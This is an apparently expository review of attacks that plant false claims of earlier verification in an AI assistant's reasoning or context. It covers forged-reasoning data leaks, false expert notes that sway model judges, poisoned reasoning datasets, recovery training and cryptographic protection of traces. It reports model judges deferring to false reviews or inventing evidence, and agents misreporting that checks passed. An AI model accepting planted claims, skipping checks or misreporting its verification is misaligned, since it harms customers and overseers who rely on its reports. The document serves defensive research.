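A false claim of earlier verification takes effect sooner because it makes the bank's rule look satisfied. An assistant that accepts the claim never sends the code, so it skips the step that would have exposed the claim as false, since the attacker couldn't have read the code back.

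A check, such as a customer reading back the right code, leaves a record, such as an entry in the log of tool calls. A claim of earlier verification is only a sentence, and anyone who can write to the context can produce it without a check or a record. *Veritas* (2026), which concerns programs that grade agents' work, gives a customer-service example in which the dialogue showed an identity check but the database had no record of one. A grading program that searched the dialogue for phrases such as "date of birth" passed the run, while one that looked for a new entry in the verification history correctly rejected it.

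A verification claim can also support another planted statement. If the trace contains a wrong phone number followed by a claim that the assistant has checked it against the bank's record, the assistant has less apparent reason to check it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Most notes about completed checks are presumably true, and an assistant that re-verified every customer before every lookup would be slow and irritating. The following calculation illustrates the trade-off, but it is not a model of what networks compute.

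Let p be the chance that the note is true, L the loss if the assistant accepts a false one, and c the cost of a check that always finds the truth. Accepting the note costs (1 − p)L on average, so the assistant should check again when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose that genuine notes are true 99% of the time and planted ones never are. If q is the chance that someone planted the note, then p = 0.99(1 − q), and therefore

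1 − p = 0.01 + 0.99q.

Let L = 100 and c = 2. If the note is surely genuine, q is zero and the expected loss from accepting it is 0.01 × 100 = 1. That is less than the cost of checking, so accepting is right. If the chance of planting is 10%, the expected loss is (0.01 + 0.099) × 100 = 10.9, and checking is right. The two options cost the same when

(0.01 + 0.99q) × 100 = 2,

which gives q = 0.01/0.99, or about 1%.

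| Chance that someone planted the note | Expected loss from accepting, L = 100 | Expected loss from accepting, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 109 |

With L = 1,000, accepting a note that is certainly genuine leads to an average loss of 10, five times the loss from checking it. The assistant should therefore always check, even if it has no reason to suspect an attack. Accepting could be right only if genuine notes were true more than 99.8% of the time.

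An easier check has a similar effect. Looking for an entry in a log takes much less effort than sending the customer another code. If that effort is counted as 0.1, the lookup is worth doing at L = 100 even when the note is surely genuine. This is one reason to keep records of checks outside the text.

The bank can estimate L and c in advance, but the assistant has to judge q from its context, and the attacker has written part of that context. A note that closely imitates the assistant's own reasoning may lead it to act as if q were zero. The average rate of planting is also a poor guide to any particular account, because attackers prefer accounts with more to steal, so q is probably highest where L is also high.

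### How much a genuine check proves

The calculation assumed a perfect check. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often agents' real checks give the right result. They ran ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Language model judges located the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the results of its later checks. The researchers then rebuilt the environment as it was at that point and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the agent's verdict was right.

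The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of runs. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. Even a truthful statement from such an agent that it tested its work and found no error is weak evidence that the work is right.

The last figure partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time and wrong ones passed about 38.6% of the time, so a pass multiplied the odds of correctness by roughly 2.3. These averages imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct. If 90% had been correct, a solution that passed the same checks would have had about a 95% chance of being right.

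If a check catches only a share d of false notes, it is worth making when

(1 − p)dL > c.

With d = 0.61 and the earlier values of L and c, the break-even chance of planting rises from about 1% to about 2.3%. A one-time code should be far more reliable than a test that an agent invents for its own program, so the 2.3% figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of the bank's actual risk.

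Other evidence suggests caution about reports of completed work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents in a working software system had reported as done. Four failed, though ten cases are too few for a reliable rate. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged 1,200 answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. They tended to favour their own answers, on average more strongly when those answers were wrong, so a second look by the same model is not an independent check.

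Condensing notes can also remove a claim's "unverified" label while keeping the claim. Hu (2026) found this in *Silence Is Endorsement*, and *FACTWASH* (2026) describes it in agents' memories.

### Forged claims in a customer database test

The first of the two studies by Illendula and colleagues is similar in subject to the bank example. They put a fictional financial database with 150 customer records into the system prompt, along with rules against sharing personal data with the user. The attacker could write only one user message, which contained a short piece of forged reasoning followed by a request for customer data. In initial tests without forged reasoning, the models refused every request.

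Illendula and colleagues wrote 100 such prompts in three families. Social engineering prompts falsely claimed trust, authority or earlier approval. Technical injection prompts exploited the structure of the model's output, and memory poisoning prompts imitated notes from the current or an earlier session. The researchers ran each prompt on each of three open-weight models ten times with reasoning tags and ten times without, for 6,000 runs. They counted a run as a leak if any complete value from the database appeared in the model's reasoning or answer.

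| Share of runs that leaked data | With reasoning tags | Without tags | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 10.6% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

Most attempts failed, but data leaked in 629 runs (10.5%). In about a fifth of those runs, the data appeared only in the reasoning trace. Excluding these trace-only leaks lowers the rate to about 8.3%. Some models repeated protected data in the trace even after identifying a likely attack, so a leak there does not show that the model accepted the forged text as true.

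Tags more than tripled the leak rate on GLM-5.3-Flash and raised it moderately on Qwen3.8-27B. The small difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is within sampling error. Each rate in the two tag columns comes from 1,000 runs but only 100 different prompts, so a few unusually effective prompts could account for much of any difference.

On GLM-5.3-Flash, tags raised the leak rate for all three families, most of all for technical injection, where it rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar but weaker pattern, with the rate for memory poisoning rising from 8.1% to 14.6%. The results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were mixed.

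All three families contain verification claims, so this breakdown does not isolate the effect of those claims. Some prompts contain a made-up memory of an identity check, others list security steps that have supposedly all passed, and others imitate a session note about a completed verification. The families also include claims of administrator approval, arguments that disclosure is harmless, and requests to display the model's reasoning, any of which could have produced a family's result.

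The assistants in this study also had no tools, so there was no identity check for them to skip. According to Illendula and colleagues, the rules prohibited sharing customer data altogether, so even a true claim of verification would not have permitted it. At the bank, however, the assistant may show the balance once the customer passes the check. A false claim might therefore succeed more often there than these rates suggest, but the study cannot show whether it would.

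### Signs of reflection and labels of trust

A claim of verification may persuade partly because it sounds like the result of careful work. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested whether text that only imitates reflection can sway a model's judgement. They asked 17 models to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and inserted a phrase such as "let me think" between the two. Although the phrase gives no reason to prefer either answer, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on the most vulnerable human-preference datasets, and typically by 2% to 9% on factual questions. Reasoning models were generally less stable than ordinary language models of similar size.

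In this test the right answer always came first and the wrong answer second, so the phrase may have moved models towards whichever answer followed it. If such phrases signal a retraction, as "Wait" may have done in Tsui's experiments, they should do harm when they follow a right answer, which is where the phrase appeared in this test.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also added fabricated arguments for the wrong answer after both options, this time in random order. A brief assertion, such as that most experts favoured the wrong answer, generally misled models more than an elaborate imitation of reflection. On the preference questions, reasoning models kept their original choice 40% of the time after the brief assertion and 60% after the imitation. The effect was smaller on factual questions, where reasoning models resisted the fabricated arguments better than ordinary models did.

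The researchers read some traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that the models repeated the fabricated arguments almost word for word. The researchers conclude that the models could not tell the inserted text from their own reasoning. Repetition alone is weak evidence for this, since a model can also repeat an argument to assess it.

A statement about reliability can also affect whether a model looks for more evidence. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, had models judge factual claims using sources labelled as high or low trust, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. In 49 of 50 comparisons, lowering the labels led models to ask for more evidence and raising them led models to ask for less. In the main test, raising the labels reduced requests for more evidence by about six percentage points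 for a small Qwen3 model the researchers had fine-tuned.

Su and colleagues consider this a proper use of the labels, and it is if the labels are accurate. But a verification claim works like a trust label, and the attacker can write it. The models in this experiment also only reported whether they wanted more evidence. No second search took place, so the result doesn't show that a model skipped a check.

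### A false report of an expert review

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, came closest to testing a verification claim directly. They studied judges, language models that grade another agent's work and can use tools to inspect it. Each judge first assessed a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessment with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

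Across four judges and five datasets, the false note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

In one case, the agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own table with 12 rows instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the expert had found every requirement met, the judge began the same way but stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete. It had seen the real tables in a listing but never queried them. It also noted that the agent seemed to have made up its own sample data, but treated this as minor.

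When the two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, they usually investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. This happened in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Brown and colleagues used a panel of language models, including Opus 4.7, to classify the reversals. The two open-weight judges more often cut the investigation short or invented evidence for the expert's verdict.

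The Claude judges were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they took more turns. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and they do not show that investigating makes a judge more deferential. A judge that finds evidence against the expert may take more turns to reconcile the two.

A verification claim can therefore do harm even if the model checks it. Even with access to the log, the bank's assistant might search it, find no sign of a code, and decide that the log must be incomplete because the note is so definite.

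Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording in a test where Sonnet 4.6 had to identify types of error in failed work. Asserting that an error was present influenced the model much more than asking it to check for that error. More confident wording had a stronger effect, and so did attributing the assertion to an expert instead of an earlier language-model judge. A note that named a reviewer but gave no finding had about the same effect as filler text of equal length.

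These notes differ from the one at the bank. They came from a supposed outside expert, and the judge had no reason to take them for its own work. In the main tests they were in the system prompt, and they had about half the effect when the researchers put them in the transcript under review instead. On four of the five datasets, false reports of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success, and the bank's note is a report of success.

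When warned that earlier reviews might be unreliable, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the expert's note corrected, from 30% to 12%. A model that discounts every report of an earlier check will therefore lose some useful information.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives a reasoning model the same false fact with and without a claim that the model has already checked it. Brown and colleagues compare a false review with no review, so the review adds both a verdict and a reason to trust it. Illendula and colleagues vary many kinds of claim at once. Chen and colleagues move the same false claim between roles but do not add a statement that the agent has verified it.

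The missing experiment would also need a baseline, because models sometimes skip checks when nobody has planted anything. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave two models small tables with one relevant value missing and a tool that could look it up. The instructions prohibited assumptions and defined a missing value as unknown, not false. In 33 of 512 runs, Qwen3-32B still gave a definite answer that the evidence did not support. Gemma 4 used the tool in all 512.

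Bronder then resumed the 33 Qwen runs from the point where the model had answered. The model withdrew its answer every time it received a tool result that contradicted the answer, but never when it received a result of the same length with no useful information. The tasks are artificial and only one of the models failed, but in these runs the model needed new evidence, not just another turn, to change its answer.

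A test at the bank could plant the wrong phone number in three versions of the text. The first would give only the number. The second would add that the assistant had already compared the number with the bank's record. The third would instead add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of extra text. The assistant could find the right number in the record with one tool call. Repeating the test with a correct number would show how often the assistant checks unnecessarily. The researchers could place each version in the trace, a user message and a tool result, as Chen and colleagues did.

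They would need to measure whether the assistant looks up the record and which number it then uses. Let a be the chance that it looks up the record, and b the chance that it uses the wrong number after doing so. If it always uses the planted number when it does not look, its overall error rate is

(1 − a) + ab.

Suppose that without the claim a is 0.8 and b is 0.05, which gives an error rate of 24%. If the claim lowers a to 0.5, the error rate rises to 52.5%. If the claim instead raises b to 0.4 and leaves a unchanged, the error rate rises to 52%. These figures are invented, but they show that two very different failures can produce almost the same error rate.

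Detecting a fall in the lookup rate from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 independent runs in each condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The runs should also cover many situations, since repeating a few prompts would mostly measure how the assistant responds to those prompts.

The choice of defence would depend on the result. If the claim mainly stops the assistant from looking up the number, the harness could require a lookup before the assistant sends a code. If the assistant looks up the right number but still trusts the note, the harness would have to take the number directly from the record.

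## Training models to recover from planted steps

To train a reasoning model to recover from planted steps, developers can insert flawed steps into its reasoning during training and reward it for a good answer anyway. They can also show it examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers.

### Flawed openings from other models

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Their method, RECAP, dates from October 2025, and the figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

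They first measured how much the start of a trace affects the answer. They took the traces that the least safe of five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models wrote for StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and had the other four models continue from the first 200 words of each. The four models' average share of safe answers fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. When the openings came from the safest model instead, the average for the other four rose from 43.9% to 63.8%. The paper reports this rise as 91.7%, but that figure averages the models' relative gains, and most of it comes from the smallest model, which went from 14.0% to 51.1%.

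The same pattern appeared in mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it was given openings from a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it was given the smaller model's openings. Training therefore has to teach a model to reject bad steps while still using good ones.

RECAP first collects flawed openings of reasoning traces. For each harmful request, a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model writes five traces, a safety classifier picks an unsafe one, and the researchers keep its first 500 words. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, they fine-tune the same model until it refuses too often, then keep the start of its reasoning.

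Half of the safety prompts and none of the mathematics problems then get a flawed opening inside the trace. The model in training writes 16 continuations for each prompt. The reward depends only on the final answer, which should be safe for a harmful request, helpful for a harmless one and correct for a mathematics problem. A flawed opening leads towards a bad answer, so the model has to stop following it to earn a high reward.

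The update compares continuations of the same prompt. If continuation i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all continuations of that prompt. If one of four continuations recovers and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. For each token t, let rᵢₜ be the probability that the updated model gives the token, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. Training maximises the average over prompts of

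J = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min(rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28)Aᵢ),

where clip limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28, so that one update cannot change the model too much. If the planted opening is ℓ tokens long, the inner sum starts at token ℓ + 1. Without an opening it starts at token 1. N is the number of tokens in the sum.

The planted words influence the continuation but are not included in the loss. If they were, each successful recovery would also make the model more likely to write such an opening itself. The rest of the formula is DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

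### Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous and 3,000 mathematics problems. They compared RECAP with several kinds of fine-tuning and with DAPO on the same prompts. The comparison with DAPO is the most informative because the two methods differ only in the planted openings.

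| Good answers | 8B model, untrained | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same requests with a flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Attacks written by experts (FORTRESS) | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
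| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already made the models much safer, even when their reasoning had a flawed opening. RECAP added 18 to 19 points with a flawed opening and 12 to 18 points on the two sets of attacks, which contain no planted reasoning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it also removed the excessive refusals that DAPO caused. The paper's headline gains of 12.3% on direct requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks are relative increases over DAPO, not percentage points.

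A language model judged most of these answers, but three human annotators rated 250 of them and found a similar gap, with 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% after DAPO. Mathematical ability did not decline. Outputs were about as long as before in most tests, but on StrongREJECT the traces and answers together were about 49% longer.

The planted openings helped only when they were unsafe. A model trained with safe openings answered only 33.9% of the WildJailbreak requests safely, compared with 63.4% for one trained with no openings and 89.5% for one trained with unsafe openings. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it learns to follow the opening it is given. Planting an unsafe opening in every safety prompt worked less well than planting one in three quarters of them, probably because the model never practiced starting safe reasoning itself.

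### Repeated and unfamiliar attacks

Two results count against the possibility that a model passes these tests by learning to spot where a planted opening ends. In the test with flawed openings, 68.9% of the first expressions of doubt came after the first quarter of the model's own continuation. On WildJailbreak, where nothing was planted, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for DAPO.

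The researchers then tried to undo the recovery. After the model had answered, they told it to ignore the discussion so far and start again, and planted the same flawed opening a second and a third time. The RECAP model's safety score fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, from about four unsafe answers in 313 to eight. DAPO's fell from 79.2% to 69.7%. In another test, they replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer at once. With RECAP, the smaller model still gave safe answers in 98.1% of cases and the larger in 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% with DAPO.

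Both attacks follow a fixed script, although Peng and colleagues call them adaptive. A real attacker would read the failed answers and rewrite the opening. Another of their tests is closer to a real attack because it uses the model's own gradients to find text that forces a compliant start to the reasoning. The RECAP model resisted 88.1% of these gradient-based attacks and DAPO 71.0%. Against four other attacks absent from training, RECAP scored between 78.9% and 84.8%, so an attacker with several attempts would still have a fair chance of succeeding.

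The gains extend to attacks unlike those in training. They also don't require openings from the model's own family, since a Qwen model trained on openings from a Llama model did about as well as one trained on Qwen openings. But every attack tries to make the model comply with a harmful request. The mathematics tests of the RECAP models used ordinary problems without false steps, and no test included a planted claim of earlier verification.

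### Examples that contain the error and its correction

In *AdvChain* (September 2025), Zhu, Wu and colleagues train models to recover by imitating examples of recovery. They argue that existing safety training shows models only flawless reasoning, so a small deviation grows until the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Their measurements show this gradual change, but for harmful requests they selected traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer. That selection guaranteed some rise in harmfulness, and the plots cannot show how common such a rise is.

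For their training set, they took safe reasoning traces from STAR-1, a public dataset, and had a stronger model insert an error and a correction. With c₁, …, cₙ as the original steps and k as the insertion point, the new trace is

c₁, …, cₖ, error, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ.

In 800 examples, the error is a passage that starts to justify a harmful request. In the other 200, it is a needless worry about a harmless one. Fine-tuning maximises

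Σ log P(trace, answer | request),

summed over all the examples.

This loss includes every token of the trace, even the error, so the model learns to write the mistake as well as the correction. RECAP avoids this. Zhu and colleagues measured attack success only on the final answer, so harmful reasoning that a model writes and then retracts would not count as a successful attack. Such reasoning could still matter to a bank, because some models in Illendula and colleagues' customer database test leaked data only in the trace.

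To test recovery, Zhu and colleagues collected 150 traces in which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had safely refused a request. A stronger model inserted a turn towards compliance into each trace, and the tested models continued from there. The attack succeeded 74.7% of the time on the original DeepSeek model, 54.7% after fine-tuning on STAR-1 and 9.3% after training with AdvChain. STAR-1 is the fairest comparison for AdvChain, since most of AdvChain's examples are STAR-1 traces with an error and a correction added. The corresponding rates on Qwen3-4B were 30.0%, 12.7% and 8.7%. STAR-1 and AdvChain differed there by only six of 150 cases, too few to be sure that AdvChain did better.

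The test errors closely resemble the training errors, because in both, a strong model inserted a change of direction into a safe trace. The gain also extended to jailbreaks in the user's message. On one set of these jailbreaks, the DeepSeek model's attack success rate fell from 45.4% to 9.3%, compared with 28.1% for STAR-1. Like RECAP, the study covered only harmful requests and excessive refusals, and it tested no verification claims.

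AdvChain caused few new refusals. The DeepSeek model refused 16.8% of the harmless XSTest requests before training, 18.0% after AdvChain and 42.0% after STAR-1. Five of six scores in mathematics and programming fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The authors consider the scores about equal to the original model's, which is reasonable for differences this small.

### Flawed steps in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of whether recovery training works on false statements. A wrong step doesn't sound harmful, so the model has to find the error to reject it. In December 2025, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* applied RECAP's idea to competition problems.

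The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the starts of solutions, each with one subtle mistake, either a calculation error such as a dropped term or a reasoning error such as a misapplied rule. They placed these flawed starts at the beginning of Qwen3-4B's reasoning and trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. They trained on 500 problems and tested on 100 others, with and without a flawed start.

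| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed starts | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error gave five points more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the flawed problems and the same score on ordinary ones. With 100 problems, the standard error of that difference is

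√(0.24 × 0.76/100 + 0.19 × 0.81/100) = 0.058,

or 5.8 points, which is more than the gain itself. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established its significance. Detecting a true gain of this size would take about 1,050 problems per condition at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, if each condition used different problems.

They also suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more vulnerable to flawed reasoning, but their evidence is a drop from 20% to 19%, a difference of one problem. In Peng and colleagues' safety tests, ordinary reinforcement learning made models much more resistant to flawed openings.

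Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the drop in accuracy caused by a flawed start. The best model solved 41% of the ordinary problems but only 24% of those with a flawed start. Training lasted only 150 steps, with two attempts per problem, so a longer run might do better. The test errors were of the same two kinds as the training errors, and the reported scores combine both, so we can't tell from them whether training on one kind helps with the other. None of the planted steps was a claim of earlier verification.

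### Warning the model instead

Retraining is expensive, so a developer might try warning the model instead. Jasmine Cui, a co-author of the paper on role confusion, tested a warning informally and reported the result in a forum comment. She added a system prompt telling the model to watch for manipulative user messages, especially imitated reasoning, and repeated the forged reasoning attack using ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

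| Attack success rate | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 96% | 97% | 88% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 96% | 92% | 83% |

The comment does not give the number of attempts, so part of the two small drops may be due to chance. The models often mentioned the warning in their traces but did not recognise the forged passage as an example of what the warning described. Cui thinks this suggests that they failed to perceive the passage's source, rather than that they ignored their instructions.

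A warning worked much better on the judge in Brown and colleagues' study, but in that study the false expert review openly came from someone else, so it was clear which text the warning referred to. The difference in results fits Cui's explanation, although the two experiments also differ in models, tasks and wording.

### The cost of doubting one's own reasoning

Ye and colleagues object to training models to distrust forged reasoning. A model that cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation has to distrust all text that sounds like reasoning, including its own. They expect three problems. Attackers can keep rewording a forgery until it no longer looks suspicious. The model uses some of its capacity to judge whether its real reasoning is legitimate. The trace also becomes a less reliable explanation of the answer, because the model no longer always acts on what the trace concludes.

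In a write-up last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist their attack. They believe the models have learned to distrust their own reasoning, with thoughts such as "this doesn't sound like my thinking", rather than to perceive roles correctly. They give no measurements for this. A model that rejects a forgery because it sounds wrong is still judging by style, and a better imitation might get past it.

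Models still don't fully resist ordinary prompt injection either. The write-up cites a May 2026 paper in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4.

If recovery training made models distrust all their reasoning, their ordinary performance should suffer. RECAP models did at least as well as DAPO models in mathematics, with slightly shorter traces, and AdvChain reduced ordinary performance only slightly. But neither method involved planting errors in mathematics problems, so the models may have learned to doubt only their reasoning about safety. Amjith and colleagues planted errors in mathematics problems, and their best model did at least as well on ordinary problems as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their two models trained on a single kind of error scored three and four points lower, which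 is within the margin of error.

The prediction about explanations has some support. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning, the RECAP models nearly always gave a safe answer that contradicted it, so someone who read only the trace would have predicted the wrong answer. When only the opening of the trace is planted, the model usually has room to write why it is departing from the planted reasoning, and the trace can still explain the answer. No one has compared how well traces predict answers before and after this training when nothing is planted.

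Another problem with the objection is that recovery training can teach a model to judge a step by its content, instead of trusting all reasoning-like text or suspecting all of it. A model can reject a plan to help with a botnet, or correct a dropped term, without knowing who wrote it. Reasoning models already did some of this in Tsui's tests, where they often corrected errors in their own turn.

Training a model to recover from planted steps works only when the model can judge a step by its content. True and false notes about an identity check can be identical, so a model that learned to doubt the false note from its wording would also doubt the true one and send another verification code every time. Ye and colleagues' objection is therefore weak for harmful plans and wrong calculations, but much stronger for verification claims.

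A version of RECAP for the bank would have to avoid this. If accepting a false note costs 100 and sending a code costs 2, as before, then always sending a code is better than always accepting when more than 2% of the training notes are false. If half the notes were false, as they might be in a direct copy of RECAP's mixture, the model would again learn to verify everyone.

Access to the log would change this. If every true note had a matching entry, no false note did, and the penalty for a lookup was only 0.1, the best policy would be to read the log and send a code only when the entry was missing. With half the notes false, the average penalty would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1, compared with 2 for always sending a code. The training would have to include true notes as well as false ones, or the model would have no reason to read the log. None of these studies has trained a model this way.

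### Poisoned training traces

A model trained on reasoning traces from elsewhere may learn from poisoned data. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, January 2026) showed that an attacker could poison a public dataset of such traces. Developers often fine-tune on these datasets, and the most popular one in the paper's survey had about 76,000 downloads a month. The traces can run to thousands of tokens each, so few people check them closely.

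This attack alters some of the reasoning in a dataset but leaves the questions and the correct final answers unchanged. A model fine-tuned on the data then behaves as the attacker wants on a subject the dataset does not cover. For example, altered reasoning about organic chemistry led to biased recommendations about online privacy. Other goals included making the model advertise products and put vulnerabilities in code.

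The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The poisoned data also improved scores on three standard reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, so a developer who chose datasets by benchmark results would have reason to pick it. Chaudhari and colleagues found that filtering out statistically unusual text did not help. Language models that reviewed the traces caught a meaningful share of the poisoned ones, but only by also rejecting many clean ones.

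Recovery training could make traces harder to review. A reviewer can normally reject a trace for containing a harmful or false step, but AdvChain's traces contain such steps by design. RECAP keeps its planted openings out of the loss, so the model does not directly imitate them, but the method still depends on the models that score the answers. The poisoning experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the whole trace, and did not include verification claims. It is not known whether poisoned traces could teach a model to accept reports of checks that never took place.

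## Protecting the trace and recording checks outside it

Providers can make it very hard for outsiders to write into a reasoning trace. This blocks prefills and direct trace edits, but a false claim can still enter a protected trace when the model reads it in a letter and repeats it. So when the model claims to have verified something earlier, the harness also needs to look for a record of that check before it allows the action.

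### Who keeps the trace

The simplest protection is to refuse prefills, but providers do this inconsistently. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and all the Gemini models tested still accepted a prefilled start to the visible answer.

An agent also needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes after a tool call. The provider can store that reasoning on its own servers and give the client only a random identifier, which leaves the client no trace to alter. Panfilov and colleagues think this rules out replaying old reasoning elsewhere, but it does so only if the provider also checks who is using the identifier, because developers often publish session logs and anyone could copy an identifier from one. Storage also costs money, complicates the API and conflicts with zero-retention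 modes, in which the provider keeps no copy of a conversation.

A provider could instead delete the reasoning after every turn. This would remove a false step, but any answer based on that step would remain in the conversation. Models may also do worse on long tasks without their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games to a harness that retains reasoning and enables compaction. The comparison combines the two settings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning.

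Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the trace and send it to the client, which returns it with the next request. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) found that altering any of the encrypted data from OpenAI or Anthropic produced an error. According to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had described its method in detail by July 2026, so much of what outsiders know about the encrypted traces comes from tests like Green's.

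### What the authentication code should cover

The error comes from a message authentication code, a short tag that the provider computes from the message and a secret key. When the client returns the message, the provider recomputes the tag and compares it with the original.

A small example shows why the client cannot forge one. Let a number m stand for the trace, and let the secret key be two random numbers a and b between 0 and 100. The tag is

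t = (am + b) mod 101,

the remainder after dividing by 101. With a = 37, b = 58 and m = 20, the sum is 798 and the tag is 91. If the client changes m to 21, the provider expects a tag of 27. The client knows only that 20 goes with 91. For every possible tag on 21, exactly one key fits both facts, so all 101 tags are equally likely and a guess succeeds once in 101 attempts. A real tag of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The provider must also use a new b for each message, because two tags made with the same key would reveal it.

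A tag on the text alone stops edits, but it doesn't stop someone from moving an unaltered block elsewhere. For that, the tag also has to cover the context:

t = MAC(k, text, user, session, model, position),

where k is the secret key. The provider recomputes the tag with the details of the current request, and the comparison fails if any of them has changed.

| What the tag covers | What it prevents |
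|---|---|
| Text | A client edits the trace |
| User | Someone inserts a block from another customer's account |
| Session | A user brings in a block from a different conversation |
| Model | A client passes one model's reasoning to another |
| Position and earlier messages | Someone reorders the blocks or changes what came before them |

The last row matters most for a provider that stores nothing, because it has only the client's word for what happened earlier. It can summarise the conversation in a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. If mᵢ is message i and H is the hash function, then

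hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

and the tag on a reasoning block covers the hash of everything before it. Changing an early message changes every later hash. At the bank, an insider could no longer take genuine reasoning written after a successful identity check and insert it into a conversation that had none.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend binding blocks to their context in this way, but warn that this could break compaction and switching between models. Compaction replaces the earlier messages, so the old tags no longer match. The provider would have to issue a new tag for the summary, and that tag would cover any false approval in the summary. A client could also resume a conversation from an earlier point, since every tag up to that point would still be valid, though an expiry time would limit this.

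### Blocks that worked in other conversations

In May 2026, Green showed that these checks did not cover a block's context. Unaltered blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic passed them in other sessions and even other accounts, so he inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. Most replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one case, though, a social security number from one session's reasoning appeared unprompted in a new session on a different account.

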